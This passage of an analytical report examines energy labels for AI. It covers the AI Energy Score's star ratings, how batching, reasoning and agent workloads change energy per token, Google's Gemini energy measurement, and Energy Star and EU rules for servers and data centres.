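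| Model | GPU energy per 1,000 requests | Stars among the first five | Stars after F enters | Stars after the split by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 Wh | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 14 Wh | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 22 Wh | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 38 Wh | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 60 Wh | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 160 Wh | – | 1 | 1 |

Model E's rating rises from one star to four and then to five, although the model itself does not change. After the split, a buyer comparing stars across the two classes would prefer E to C, even though E uses nearly three times as much energy.

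Energy Star's thresholds also depend on the market at the time the EPA sets them. But each threshold stays fixed until the next revision, so an inefficient new refrigerator does not help other models qualify.

### What the leaderboard shows

On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, small models built for one job use far less energy than general-purpose ones. For classifying short texts such as film reviews, the most efficient specialised models used 0.22 watt-hours per 1,000 requests. T5-11B, a general-purpose language model, used 27.79, more than a hundred times as much.

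Models with the same star rating can differ greatly in energy use. On the task of finding the answer to a question in a given passage, T5-11B used so much energy (178 watt-hours) that 15 of the 18 models got five stars. Energy use among those 15 ranged from 0.06 to 34.36 watt-hours, a more than 500-fold difference.

The project planned to update the leaderboard every six months and recalculate all the stars each time. Hugging Face announced the first update for September 2025, and it appeared in December. The project seems not to have recalculated the stars. It left the February ratings unchanged and rated the new models only against one another, so the table now mixes two scales. Llama-2-13b, tested in February, has one star at 26.10 watt-hours, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, tested in December, has four stars at 27.12. Among the largest models, Llama-2-70b has five stars at 1,649 watt-hours and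 GLM-4.6 has one star at 1,274.

IBM's granite-4.0-h-tiny is a real counterpart to the invented model F. It used 81.82 watt-hours, more than twice as much as any of the other eleven December models in class A. Seven of those eleven got five stars and four got four. Without the IBM model, the same rule would have given only two of them five stars, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B would have dropped from four stars to two.

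The hardware used for the tests is also somewhat uncertain. When Hugging Face announced the September version, one of its researchers told a reader that the experiments in the announcement post had run on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The leaderboard's tables don't list hardware, so they don't show whether the project repeated those tests on the H100.

### Reasoning switched on

The December update added a separate task for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The main finding, reported in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025), was that across 40 open models, those with reasoning on used 30 times as much energy on average as those that lacked the feature or had it switched off. The researchers attributed much of the increase to longer answers.

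For individual models the leaderboard and the article give these figures, in watt-hours per 1,000 requests:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.8 | 547 | 46 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 50 | 7,627 | about 150 times |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 4.2 | 1,479 | 352 times |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.4 | 9,462 | 514 times |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.4 | 12,791 | 697 times |

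All five increases are well above the average of 30, so the average must depend heavily on which models it includes and how the researchers calculated it. An earlier version of Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) gave the average as 100 times. The DeepSeek figure is also puzzling, because this model of 70 billion parameters used 50 watt-hours with reasoning off, while Llama-2-70b, which is the same size, had used 1,649 in February. Either the answers were much shorter or the test conditions had changed. The multiples are rough, but reasoning clearly uses more energy, since no plausible correction would close gaps this large.

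Reasoning also means that a model can have more than one rating. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has five stars for ordinary text generation and two for reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lets the user choose how much reasoning it does, and it used 1,136 watt-hours on the low setting and 5,512 on the high one. The leaderboard rates the settings separately, with five stars for low and four for high. This is sensible for a model with three settings, but a label on the model's name would still need to show which setting it covers.

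### Which developers took part

Anyone can submit an open model, because Hugging Face can download it and run the test. For closed models, the project built a sealed software package that developers can run privately on their own H100s. Developers then upload the log files and attest to their accuracy. This resembles Energy Star before 2011, when the EPA mostly relied on manufacturers' own figures.

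Two months after the launch, the organisers said that the offer had failed. Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* (14 April 2025) reported that closed-model providers "have yet to submit their in-production models for testing" or share the data in any other way. It also noted that 15 of the 20 most-used models that month on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, were closed.

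Salesforce is a partial exception. At the launch, it promised to be the first developer to disclose such data for its proprietary models, and several of its models are on the leaderboard, including TextBase-70B with five stars. But Salesforce was one of the project's founders, and its models are not among the most widely used.

Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (September 2026) reported that no AI company had yet published a comparison of its models' energy use. Google and OpenAI have given figures for a typical request, but those do not help a customer choose between models.

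The companies have not explained publicly why they do not take part. One reason may be that rivals could use a standard energy figure to help estimate a model's size, which developers usually keep secret. Google has a more practical obstacle, because it serves its Gemini models on its own TPUs and the test must be run on the H100.

Boris Gamazaychikov, who led the project with Luccioni while at Salesforce, now runs the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm. In September 2026 it released CLEER, a tool for estimating the energy use that companies will not disclose. The firm measured more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs, matched each closed model to open ones that perform similarly, and used those measurements to estimate the closed model's energy use. It estimates that the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task by a factor of more than 30. It also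 found that the cheaper model used more energy in about one in five comparisons, so price is an unreliable substitute for an energy label. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap that a provider who thinks the estimates are wrong should "prove it with some actual data".

The firm still recommends the AI Energy Score for open models. But the leaderboard's last update was in December 2025, so it has missed its six-monthly schedule again and includes no models released in 2026.

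### The objections and the organisers' answers

One objection to the score is that it ignores the quality of the answers. The most efficient text generator on the leaderboard is distilgpt2, a compressed version of a 2019 model, which has five stars at 1.31 watt-hours. Microsoft's phi-4, which is far more capable, has one star at 28.74 watt-hours. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) contrasts language models with light bulbs. A buyer can choose between a 75-watt incandescent bulb and an 11-watt LED on energy alone because both give 1,000 lumens. Language models differ in the quality of their output, and most users cannot judge how large the difference is.

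The organisers answer that users should weigh the stars together with accuracy and speed. That is reasonable advice for an engineer, but the label shows neither accuracy nor speed. A fairer measure would divide the energy by the share of answers that are right. If one model uses 10 watt-hours per 1,000 requests and gets 40% right, it uses 25 watt-hours per 1,000 correct answers. A second model that uses 18 watt-hours per 1,000 requests and gets 90% right uses only 20. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) proposes a similar score, with a minimum pass rate so that inaccurate models cannot win by using little energy. It had enough matching data to score only two models.

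The second objection is that operators run models on many chips besides the H100, and a model may do relatively better on one than on another. The organisers reply that a single chip gives an "apples-to-apples" comparison, and they publish instructions for testing on others, although those results cannot go on the leaderboard. Using one chip does separate the model's effect from the hardware's, which a label for models needs, but the result provides little information about performance on other chips.

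The score also counts only the GPU's energy use. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) argues for including all the equipment that serves a request. The AI Energy Score project records processor and memory energy but leaves them out of the score to reduce variation between test machines. Users who want a total can add the other equipment and multiply by the building's PUE. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, multiplies GPU-only figures by 1.72 to approximate the total, based on Google's measurements. Multiplying every score by the same number would leave the stars unchanged, so the omission matters more to somebody estimating an electricity bill than to somebody choosing between two models.

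The most serious objection is that the test does not resemble live service, because it processes one request at a time while operators process many together. Microsoft researchers found in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that estimates based on unrealistic conditions like these had overstated energy use by 4 to 20 times. The organisers chose a batch size of one so that every model would be tested under the same conditions, and they said in 2025 that they were studying the effect of batching.

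Equal test conditions would be enough to compare models fairly if batching helped every model by the same factor, but the leaderboard results cast doubt on this. SmolLM-135M used 7.28 watt-hours and SmolLM-1.7B used 7.64, despite having more than twelve times as many parameters. Neither model keeps an H100 busy with a single request, so the similar results probably reflect the power the chip draws regardless of load. Llama-2-70b used 63 times as much energy as Llama-2-13b, with only 5.4 times as many parameters. It needs several GPUs, which probably spent much of the test waiting for one another. Both gaps, and the star ratings, could be quite different in a busy data centre.

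Gamazaychikov's newer tool, the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, addresses many of these limitations. Its tests cover different hardware and batch sizes, and its figures include the energy used by the rest of the server, idle capacity and cooling.

### Whether anyone has bought by the stars

There appears to be no published case of a buyer choosing a model because of its stars. To encourage such choices after the providers of closed models did not take part, Hugging Face appealed to their corporate customers and offered sample wording for tenders and contracts. The suggested clause requires a supplier to provide an AI Energy Score "or an equivalent" for each model, or else disclose its energy use in other ways, and failure to disclose may count as a breach of contract. This copies the most successful part of Energy Star's history, the federal government's order to buy labelled computers.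 But no customer as large as the federal government has adopted the clause, and a company that wants one of the leading closed models has no rated alternative it could threaten to switch to.

Some companies have shown interest. A sustainability director at L'Oréal endorsed the score at its launch, and the online marketplace Etsy, the investment firm Hg and the tax-software company Sovos helped to test CLEER. These companies wanted figures for their environmental accounts, which does not mean they changed what they buy. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, a study of Australian universities, Garland and Heneghan (2026) cite the score as a sign that star ratings are feasible, but would make a rating only one factor in procurement.

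The best evidence on users comes from an experiment in which Klesel and Messer asked 365 people to choose between a large, powerful language model and a small, efficient one. Information about energy use raised the odds of choosing the small model more than twelvefold. If 20% of people would have chosen it without the information, that increase would bring the share to about 75%. Green attitudes mattered less than whether people saw the information.

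That is a far stronger response than most studies of appliance labels have found, and it probably overstates the effect a label would have in practice. The participants made one choice in a study, and none of their own work depended on the answer. Those who chose the small model also reported lower satisfaction and quality, which the researchers attribute to a placebo effect because participants expected less of an "eco-friendly" model. Refrigerator buyers in Houde's data paid extra for the Energy Star logo, perhaps because they took it as a sign of quality. A green label on a language model may have the opposite effect, and users who think they have the inferior model can switch back with one click.

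## How workload changes the energy used by the same model

Testing one request at a time, as the AI Energy Score does, can distort the result because the energy a chip uses for each token depends on its speed as well as its power:

Joules per token = power in watts ÷ tokens per second

An accelerator that draws 700 watts uses 14 joules per token when it generates 50 tokens a second for one user. When it generates 2,000 tokens a second for many users, it uses 0.35 joules per token, one-fortieth as much.

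Measurements on real hardware give a gap nearly as wide. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs:

| | One maths problem at a time | Many chat requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the two GPUs | about 840 W | 802 W |
| Tokens per second | about 48 | 1,494 |
| GPU energy per token | 17.5 J | 0.54 J |
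| Whole-server energy per token | 29.8 J | 0.92 J |

The server used 32 times as much energy per token when it worked on one problem at a time. The prompts also differed, but the main cause was the lack of batching. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time when it handles a single request. With a batch, the chip can use each read for several requests. The chip also draws some power regardless of load, and batching spreads that power over more tokens.

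### How ML.ENERGY measures a busy chip

ML.ENERGY, a benchmark from the University of Michigan, tests open models under conditions close to those of a live service. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, explain the procedure. They submit all the test requests at once and wait until the batch reaches the maximum size they have set. While the batch stays full, they record the GPUs' energy and count the tokens:

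Energy per answer = (energy in that period ÷ tokens written in it) × average tokens per answer

The measurements leave out the start and end of the run, when the batch is only partly full and each token uses more energy. They give energy per answer because some models write longer answers than others. Given the same prompts, Mistral Large's answers were 36% longer on average than those of Mixtral 8x7B, and a figure per token would not include the energy used for the extra length. They also use the chip's actual energy use. Estimates based on its rated power were up to 4.1 times too high.

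*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and its Blackwell successor, the B200. Larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. On one B200, Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, used 0.209 joules per token when handling 128 chat requests at once and 0.151 when handling up to 512. The gain shrinks as the chip approaches full use. Larger batches also make users wait longer for each token, so an operator who promises fast replies cannot always choose the most efficient size.

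Operators can only batch requests that have arrived, so a server can use more energy per token when traffic is light. Luo and colleagues sent chat requests to their server at different rates. It used 2.96 joules per token at one request a second and 0.92 at 16 a second. GPU power rose by only 21% between those rates, while output rose 3.7 times. Nearly all of the gain had come by eight requests a second, when the server was close to its limit. A service that is quiet at night could therefore use about three times as much energy per token then as at its daytime peak.

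### Prompt and answer length

A model has to read the whole prompt before it writes anything. The energy of a batch therefore has a fixed part, mostly for reading the prompts, and a part that grows with the length of the answers:

Energy of a batch = fixed energy + (tokens per answer × energy per step)

In each step the model writes one more token of every answer in the batch. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, tested this on small models. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, 16 prompts at once of roughly 4,000 tokens each, on an Nvidia H200:

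| | 10-token answers | 512-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPU energy for the batch | 1,190 J | 5,930 J |
| Energy per request | 74 J | 371 J |
| Energy per token written | 7.46 J | 0.72 J |

Energy per token fell by 90%, but each request used five times as much energy. A label showing only joules per token would favour a model that writes long answers.

Long prompts also reduce the benefit of batching. With 10-token answers and 512-token prompts, a batch of 16 used 6.3 times less energy per token than a single request. With 4,096-token prompts, it used only 1.17 times less, because reading one long prompt already takes up most of the chip's capacity.

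Very long answers use more energy per token because the model stores intermediate results for the whole conversation so far and reads them to write each new token. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B used 0.55 joules per token for 128-token answers and 2.36 for 8,192-token answers. They used random text and general research software, so the ratio between these figures is a better guide to live services than the joule values.

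### Hidden reasoning

The intermediate steps that reasoning models write cost energy even when the user never sees them. Chung and colleagues compared Qwen 3 32B on ordinary chat, with reasoning off, and on graduate-level science questions, with reasoning on. Each test used the most efficient batch size on one B200:

| | Chat | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
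| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| GPU energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| GPU energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The answers were 11 times as long and each token took 2.1 times as much energy, so each answer used about 23 times as much energy. Each token took more energy partly because long answers fill the chip's memory, so it can process fewer requests at once. Across all the models tested, the average difference was 25-fold.

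The 23-fold gap comes from a comparison that changed both the questions and the reasoning setting. Luo and colleagues gave their model the same competition maths problems with reasoning on and off, and it wrote 10,506 tokens per problem with reasoning and 5,991 without. Reasoning raised the energy per problem by 76% on this set and by 21% on an easier one. The model wrote long answers to the hard problems even without reasoning, so much of the 23-fold gap probably comes from the questions.

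A label's energy test would also have to allow enough tokens for the model to finish its answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens with reasoning on. The model used all of them for reasoning, gave no final answers and scored 8.4%. With reasoning off, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased its score on school maths problems from 52% to 93%. If the limit were too low, the test would record low energy use for a model that had not completed the task.

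### Agents that make many calls

An AI agent calls the model repeatedly during a task, running a command or test after each call and adding the result to its context. Luo and colleagues measured the energy used by 50 software-repair tasks, run one at a time, and found an average of 2,989 kilojoules (830 watt-hours) per task. At the server's average draw of 1,406 watts, that is about 35 minutes per task.

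The agent used 58.4 joules per token written, 63 times as much as the same server used when it was busy with chat. Most of the difference came from running alone on the server. A single maths problem run alone used 32 times as much energy per token as busy chat, and the agent used about twice as much as the maths problem. That doubling came partly from rereading a growing context and partly from waiting for commands to run, when GPU power fell from around 800 watts to around 150 but the server's CPUs kept working.

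In a shared service, other customers' requests would fill those pauses. The 830 watt-hours is therefore the energy used by a private server running one agent, and a commercial service should use much less. At the busy server's 0.92 joules per token, the agent's output would have taken 13 watt-hours, although that figure leaves out most of the energy used for rereading.

### Chips and number formats

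A newer chip usually uses less energy for the same model. Chung and colleagues found that the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models at the same limits on response time. The median reduction was 35%, but results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. Most of the cases where the H100 used notably less energy had tight time limits. When users had to receive a token every 50 milliseconds, one reasoning model used less energy on two H100s, which could handle 128 requests at once, than on a single B200, which could handle 64.

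The most energy-efficient number of chips depends on memory. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, fits on one H100, but the remaining memory limits the batch size to 64. Two H100s allow a batch size of 2,048 and cut the model's minimum energy per token by 68%. A single B200 has enough memory for large batches of this model, so adding a second increases the energy used.

The effect of a model's number format on energy use also depends on how many requests the model handles at once. With 8 to 16 requests, 8-bit versions of models used more energy than 16-bit versions in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. With 65 to 256 requests, they used less in 11 of 12, by a median of 11%. The 8-bit versions need extra steps to convert numbers, and small batches can't make full use of their faster arithmetic. A test with a batch size of one, like the AI Energy Score's, would therefore probably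 favour 16-bit versions that use more energy in a busy data centre.

The same power limit can reduce energy use for one workload and increase it for another. When Luo and colleagues capped each GPU at 300 watts, single maths problems ran at a third of the speed and used 2.5 times as much energy per token as under a 400-watt cap. With four chat requests arriving each second, the 300-watt cap gave the lowest energy per token of all the settings tested.

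Sometimes a server's CPUs limit the work instead of its GPU. When users sent video to a small Qwen model, the CPUs could not prepare the frames fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Replacing only the GPU with a faster one would have left more GPU capacity idle.

In these tests, server load affected energy use more than hardware did. Moving from the H100 to the B200 typically saved about a third of the energy, while filling one server with requests cut its energy per token by 97%. Nvidia's reported elevenfold gain from GB300 to Vera Rubin came from both, because the newer system also handled far more requests at once.

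### Google's measurement of Gemini

Benchmarks have to imitate a live service, but a provider can measure the energy its own service uses. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* describes how Google's engineers did this for text prompts to the Gemini app in May 2025. They measured power at the machines' power supplies, multiplied it by the time each machine spent on Gemini, added the data center's energy overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts. They included the smaller models that route and score prompts, but left out training, users' devices and the network.

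The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips accounted for 0.14, the servers' processors and memory for 0.06, and idle machines kept ready for surges or failures for 0.02. Cooling and power conversion took another 0.02.

The engineers also gave a figure of 0.10 watt-hours per prompt to match the way outside researchers usually measure. Counting only the active chips lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14, and counting only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt lowers it to 0.10.

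The energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Google attributed a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines.

One criticism is that a median hides energy-intensive requests. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt, rather than ranking individual prompts, and published the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Suppose a service sends 60% of its prompts to a small model that averages 0.2 watt-hours, 30% to a medium model that averages 1, and 10% to a large model that averages 10. The published figure would be 0.2 watt-hours, while the true average would be 1.42, about seven times as high. The published figure would stay the same even if the large model's energy use doubled.

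Long prompts to the small model would still count, because they raise that model's average. The method also affects the trend, because an operator that moved its typical prompts to a smaller model would cut the median immediately, even if its hardest prompts still went to an energy-intensive one. Google lists smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, among the reasons for the 33-fold reduction, so that figure does not measure the change in the service's total energy use.

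The engineers argue that the median better reflects a typical user's impact, because a few energy-intensive prompts distort the average and the number of such prompts varies over time. The median is reasonable for a user who wants to know how much energy one question uses. But the paper gives neither the number of prompts nor the total energy, so outsiders cannot calculate the average. The Microsoft paper *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* also criticizes such disclosures for omitting the length of requests and the mix of models. OpenAI published its figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query without explaining how it was calculated or what it covered.

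### Boundary and load

Differences in what each figure counts explain only part of the disagreement between published numbers:

| Figure | Parts of the system counted | How busy the chips were |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | AI chips | One request at a time |
| ML.ENERGY | AI chips | Full batches |
| Google, 0.10 Wh | AI chips | Most efficient tenth of data centres |
| Google, 0.24 Wh | AI chips, rest of the server, idle machines, building | Actual use |

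The AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY use the same measurement boundary, but after adjusting for number format, the Microsoft researchers put Llama 3.1 70B at 1.01 watt-hours per request on the AI Energy Score and 0.04 on ML.ENERGY, a 25-fold gap. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but load is the obvious cause. By comparison, widening the boundary from the active chips to everything Google counted raised Google's figure by a factor of only 1.7.

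No single multiplier converts energy measured at one boundary to energy measured at another. In Google's fleet, the processors and memory add 43% to the energy of the AI chips. In the server that Luo and colleagues tested, which pairs two GPUs with two large processors, everything outside the GPUs adds 70% to 80% to the GPUs' energy, not counting idle machines or cooling.

### From chat answers to agent tasks

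TokWatt, Bahi's database of published estimates, adjusts figures from different studies so that they all cover the energy used by the server and the building. Its 33 estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours, a factor of about 100. The five that describe the standard ChatGPT or Gemini service, or a typical large commercial service, are between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. Estimates for the same task on the same kind of system therefore agree well, though of these five, only Google's is a measurement. One of the others is a statement by OpenAI, and three are modeled estimates.

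The differences between tasks are much larger:

| Task | Reference value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh |

On these figures, an agent task uses about 440 times as much energy as a chat answer. The agent value is one of the weakest in the database. It comes from one user's log of coding sessions multiplied by estimates of energy per token, not from metering. Luo and colleagues used a meter, but on a private server, and their result was more than five times as high. An agent task probably uses hundreds of times as much energy as a chat answer, but the evidence does not support a more exact ratio.

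A small share of heavy requests can use most of the energy. The Microsoft researchers estimated that a billion ordinary queries a day would use about 0.7 gigawatt-hours, and that the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours if a tenth of them were long reasoning queries. Garland and Heneghan found a similar pattern when they modelled AI use at Australian universities. In their model, the top tenth of requests use 58% of the energy, and the average request uses 0.80 watt-hours, compared with a median of 0.30. They borrowed several assumptions from the Microsoft model, so the two results are not fully independent.

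An institution that estimates its energy use from a typical figure per message can underestimate the total. In one example, a university with 20,000 students sends about 17.2 million messages a year. Multiplying that number by the median energy per message gives 5.1 megawatt-hours, but the modelled total is 17.3. Much of the shortfall comes from using a median instead of an average. The rest comes mainly from differences in the mix of tasks and from extra model calls that users never see, such as those an agent makes. By 2030, in a scenario with heavy use of agents, the same calculation would underestimate the total by a factor of about 15.

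### What a single label value could state

A single value could represent the energy a chip or model used in one named test. For example, 0.15 joules per token is meaningful as the GPU energy Qwen 3 32B used on one B200 while answering chat prompts in batches of up to 512. A buyer could fairly compare it with another chip's result under the same conditions.

An energy label on an AI chip could not show the buyer how much energy the chip would use in service. The same chip and model used twice as much energy per token on reasoning tasks, even with full batches. The label would also rank products less reliably than a refrigerator label does, because which of two AI systems uses less energy can change with the batch size or the time limit.

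Garland and Heneghan say a provider publishing an energy figure would also have to publish the task, the length of prompts and answers, the model and type of hardware, how busy the machines were, the measurement boundary, and whether the figure is a mean or a median. They also want quality and speed reported. This is too much information for a badge, though it would fit on a data sheet.

Separate ratings for chat, coding, reasoning and other tasks would help. They would prevent a comparison between a chat figure and an agent figure, which is the largest source of confusion. Garland and Heneghan's modelled figures show how much variation would remain within each class:

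| Type of request | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh | 0.86 Wh |
| Code completion | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh | 1.70 Wh |
| Reasoning | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh | 5.30 Wh |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh | 20.45 Wh |
| All requests | 0.30 Wh | 0.80 Wh | 2.78 Wh |

When all classes of request are mixed, one request in twenty uses at least 9 times the median energy. Within a single class, one in twenty still uses at least 6 to 8 times the median. Knowing a request's class therefore helps little in predicting its energy use. Classes are more useful to an organisation that makes millions of requests, because it can multiply each class's mean by the number of requests it makes in that class. The modelled spread combines four assumed model designs, so the energy used by one model on a fixed set of prompts should vary less.

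Rating systems separately for each class of task would not remove the effect of load. On one server answering the same kind of chat request, load changed energy per token by a factor of three. A rating would need results at several load levels, which Energy Star's server test already includes. With those results, ratings by task class could probably rank systems well enough for chat or code completion. For agents, the spread would stay too wide because the number of steps depends on the task and the user. Estimates for a single agent task range from about 50 to 830 watt-hours.

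## Labels for data centres and energy disclosure by law

A whole data centre can be rated without a standard workload because the operator adds up a year of meter readings, which cover both quiet and busy periods. The EPA has labelled data centres this way since June 2010 under Energy Star's building certification. The European Union has gone further by requiring large sites to report their energy use, and it plans to publish a grade for each from 2027.

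### How a data centre earns the Energy Star label

Energy Star scores many kinds of building from 1 to 100 against similar buildings, and a building needs at least 75 to earn the label. For most types, the score depends on energy use per square foot. The EPA rejected that measure for data centres because some pack far more equipment into a room than others, and chose PUE instead. An official told Data Center Knowledge, in *Energy Star for Data Centers is Launched*, that the agency wanted "something really simple" that would motivate savings in buildings.

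A technical reference from ENERGY STAR (2018) explains the calculation. The EPA surveyed operators and used the results from 61 stand-alone sites, whose PUE averaged 1.924 and ranged from 1.362 to 3.598. Larger sites tended to do better, so the method first predicts a PUE for a site of a given size:

Predicted PUE = 1.924 − 0.9506 × (annual IT energy − 0.2091)

IT energy means the electricity that reaches the computers, converted to primary energy in trillions of British thermal units. The formula caps this value at 0.4, equivalent to a steady draw of about 4.8 megawatts. The EPA then divides the actual PUE by the predicted one. A score of 75 requires a ratio below 0.8648, which about a quarter of the surveyed sites achieved.

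In the EPA's worked example, a site whose computers draw nearly one megawatt has a predicted PUE of 2.046 and an actual PUE of 1.791. The ratio of actual to predicted PUE is 0.875, which gives the site a score of 72, and it narrowly misses the label. It would have earned the label with a PUE below 1.77. For a site at or above the size cap, the predicted PUE is 1.74 and the pass mark is about 1.5.

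The PUE levels needed for the label are easy to reach today. According to EPA's 2021 announcement *ENERGY STAR Expands Efforts to Improve Energy Efficiency of U.S. Data Centers*, the survey data came from 2008, so the label identifies sites that would have been in the top quarter then. Many small data centres would now earn the label with a PUE of 1.5 to 1.7, the IEA's range for older and company-run sites. A large site with a PUE of 1.2 scores 98 out of 100, so the score can barely distinguish it from a more efficient one.

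The EPA planned to replace the survey in 2021 with help from The Green Grid and expected to update the score by early 2023. There appears to be no published update.

### What PUE leaves out

PUE counts all the electricity that reaches a computer as useful, whether the computer is working or idle. Suppose two invented sites do the same work, but the computers at Site A are old and often idle:

| | Site A | Site B |
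|---|---|---|
| Power drawn by computers | 1,000 kW | 500 kW |
| Cooling and power conversion | 100 kW | 200 kW |
| Total | 1,100 kW | 700 kW |
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.40 |

Site A has an excellent PUE and uses 57% more electricity than Site B.

An operator can also make PUE worse by saving energy. Suppose a site's computers draw 1,000 kilowatts and everything else draws 240, for a PUE of 1.24. The operator switches off 200 kilowatts of idle servers. The overhead falls only to 220 kilowatts, because some cooling and conversion losses do not depend on load. The site now uses 18% less electricity, but its PUE has risen to 1.275 (1,020 ÷ 800).

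Liquid cooling can also raise a site's PUE while cutting its power use. Fans inside a server count as IT equipment, while pumps elsewhere in the building count as overhead. If a site draws 1,000 kilowatts for its servers, including 100 for their fans, and 150 for overhead, its PUE is 1.15. Replacing the fans with 50 kilowatts of pumps cuts the total from 1,150 to 1,100 kilowatts but raises PUE to 1.22. MLPerf Power leaves out the pumps, so it is biased in favour of liquid cooling.

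Spare machines and network switches also count as IT equipment. To estimate the energy of an AI request, Garland and Heneghan multiply the active machines' energy by PUE and then by 1.31 to allow for uneven demand during the day (1.08), networking (1.10) and spare capacity (1.10). These three values are assumptions, but together they add more energy than cooling and power conversion do in a building with a PUE of 1.2.

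Cutting PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 saves about 8% of a site's electricity. Filling a lightly loaded AI server with requests can cut its energy per token by two-thirds, but a data centre label would not reflect that saving.

### Which sites earned the label

By April 2011 only eight data centres had earned the label, as McLaughlin reported in *Few data centers earn Energy Star label*. The EPA's online tool held data on more than 600 stand-alone data centres, but only about 125 had enough information for a score. Applicants needed twelve months of IT energy data, and few operators measured it. Of some 17,000 buildings in the tool that were reported to have any kind of data centre, about 400 had an IT energy reading.

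The total number of data centres to earn the ENERGY STAR label passed 190 in 2021, and an ENERGY STAR list showed 314 in March 2026. The list includes every site that has ever held the label, such as a 3M building that last earned it in 2010, and many of these sites have no label for 2025.

More than 50 of the 314 labelled sites belong to Digital Realty, which rents out data-centre space. Its customers generally choose and run their own computers, so Digital Realty controls the cooling and power supply but not how efficiently the servers work. PUE is therefore a good measure of Digital Realty's own efficiency. It is much less informative for a company such as Microsoft, which has one labelled site in Illinois and controls the servers as well as the building.

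Some developers want Energy Star recognition before a site opens. Facilities Dive reported in 2026 that Prime Data Centers planned to seek "Designed to Earn the Energy Star" status, which requires a design score of at least 80, for all its eligible US sites. Developers abandoned 25 major US projects in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024, according to the same article. A government-backed mark may help a developer win over planning officials and neighbours, even if no customer asks for it.

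### Europe's minimum standard for servers

In Europe, servers must meet a legal minimum. Regulation (EU) 2019/424 has applied since March 2020, and a manufacturer cannot sell a server in the EU that fails it. The regulation uses the same SERT score as Energy Star's server label, but sets a much lower bar:

| Server | EU legal minimum | Energy Star Version 4.0 (rack servers) |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 9.0 | 26.4 |
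| Two processors | 9.5 | 30.4 |

The regulation also limits idle power, which Energy Star no longer does. The basic allowance is 25 watts for a server with one processor and 38 watts for one with two, and the regulation allows more for extra memory and other components. Since January 2023, ordinary single-output power supplies have had to be 96% efficient at half load.

The idle and efficiency limits in Europe's compulsory standard exempt high-performance computing servers and servers with built-in accelerators, so the standard excludes much of the same AI equipment as the voluntary American label. A 2021 amendment mostly clarified definitions and testing rules. The regulation required the Commission to assess by March 2022 whether the limits needed revision.

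### Reporting by data centres

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of larger data centres to publish information on their energy performance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (European Commission, 2024) sets out what they must send to a European database. It covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, a threshold that four of Nvidia's Blackwell racks would exceed.

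Operators report total energy, IT energy, water use, waste heat and renewable energy, along with measures of computing capacity and data traffic. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. The European Commission publishes aggregated figures on a dashboard, but the regulation keeps the figures for individual sites confidential, so customers cannot use the dashboard to compare two data centres.

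Data centre operators consider much of the information they must report commercially sensitive. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) describes confidentiality as one of the main difficulties with the reporting rules. A rival could use energy and capacity figures to work out how full a site is or how fast it is growing.

### The A to G rating

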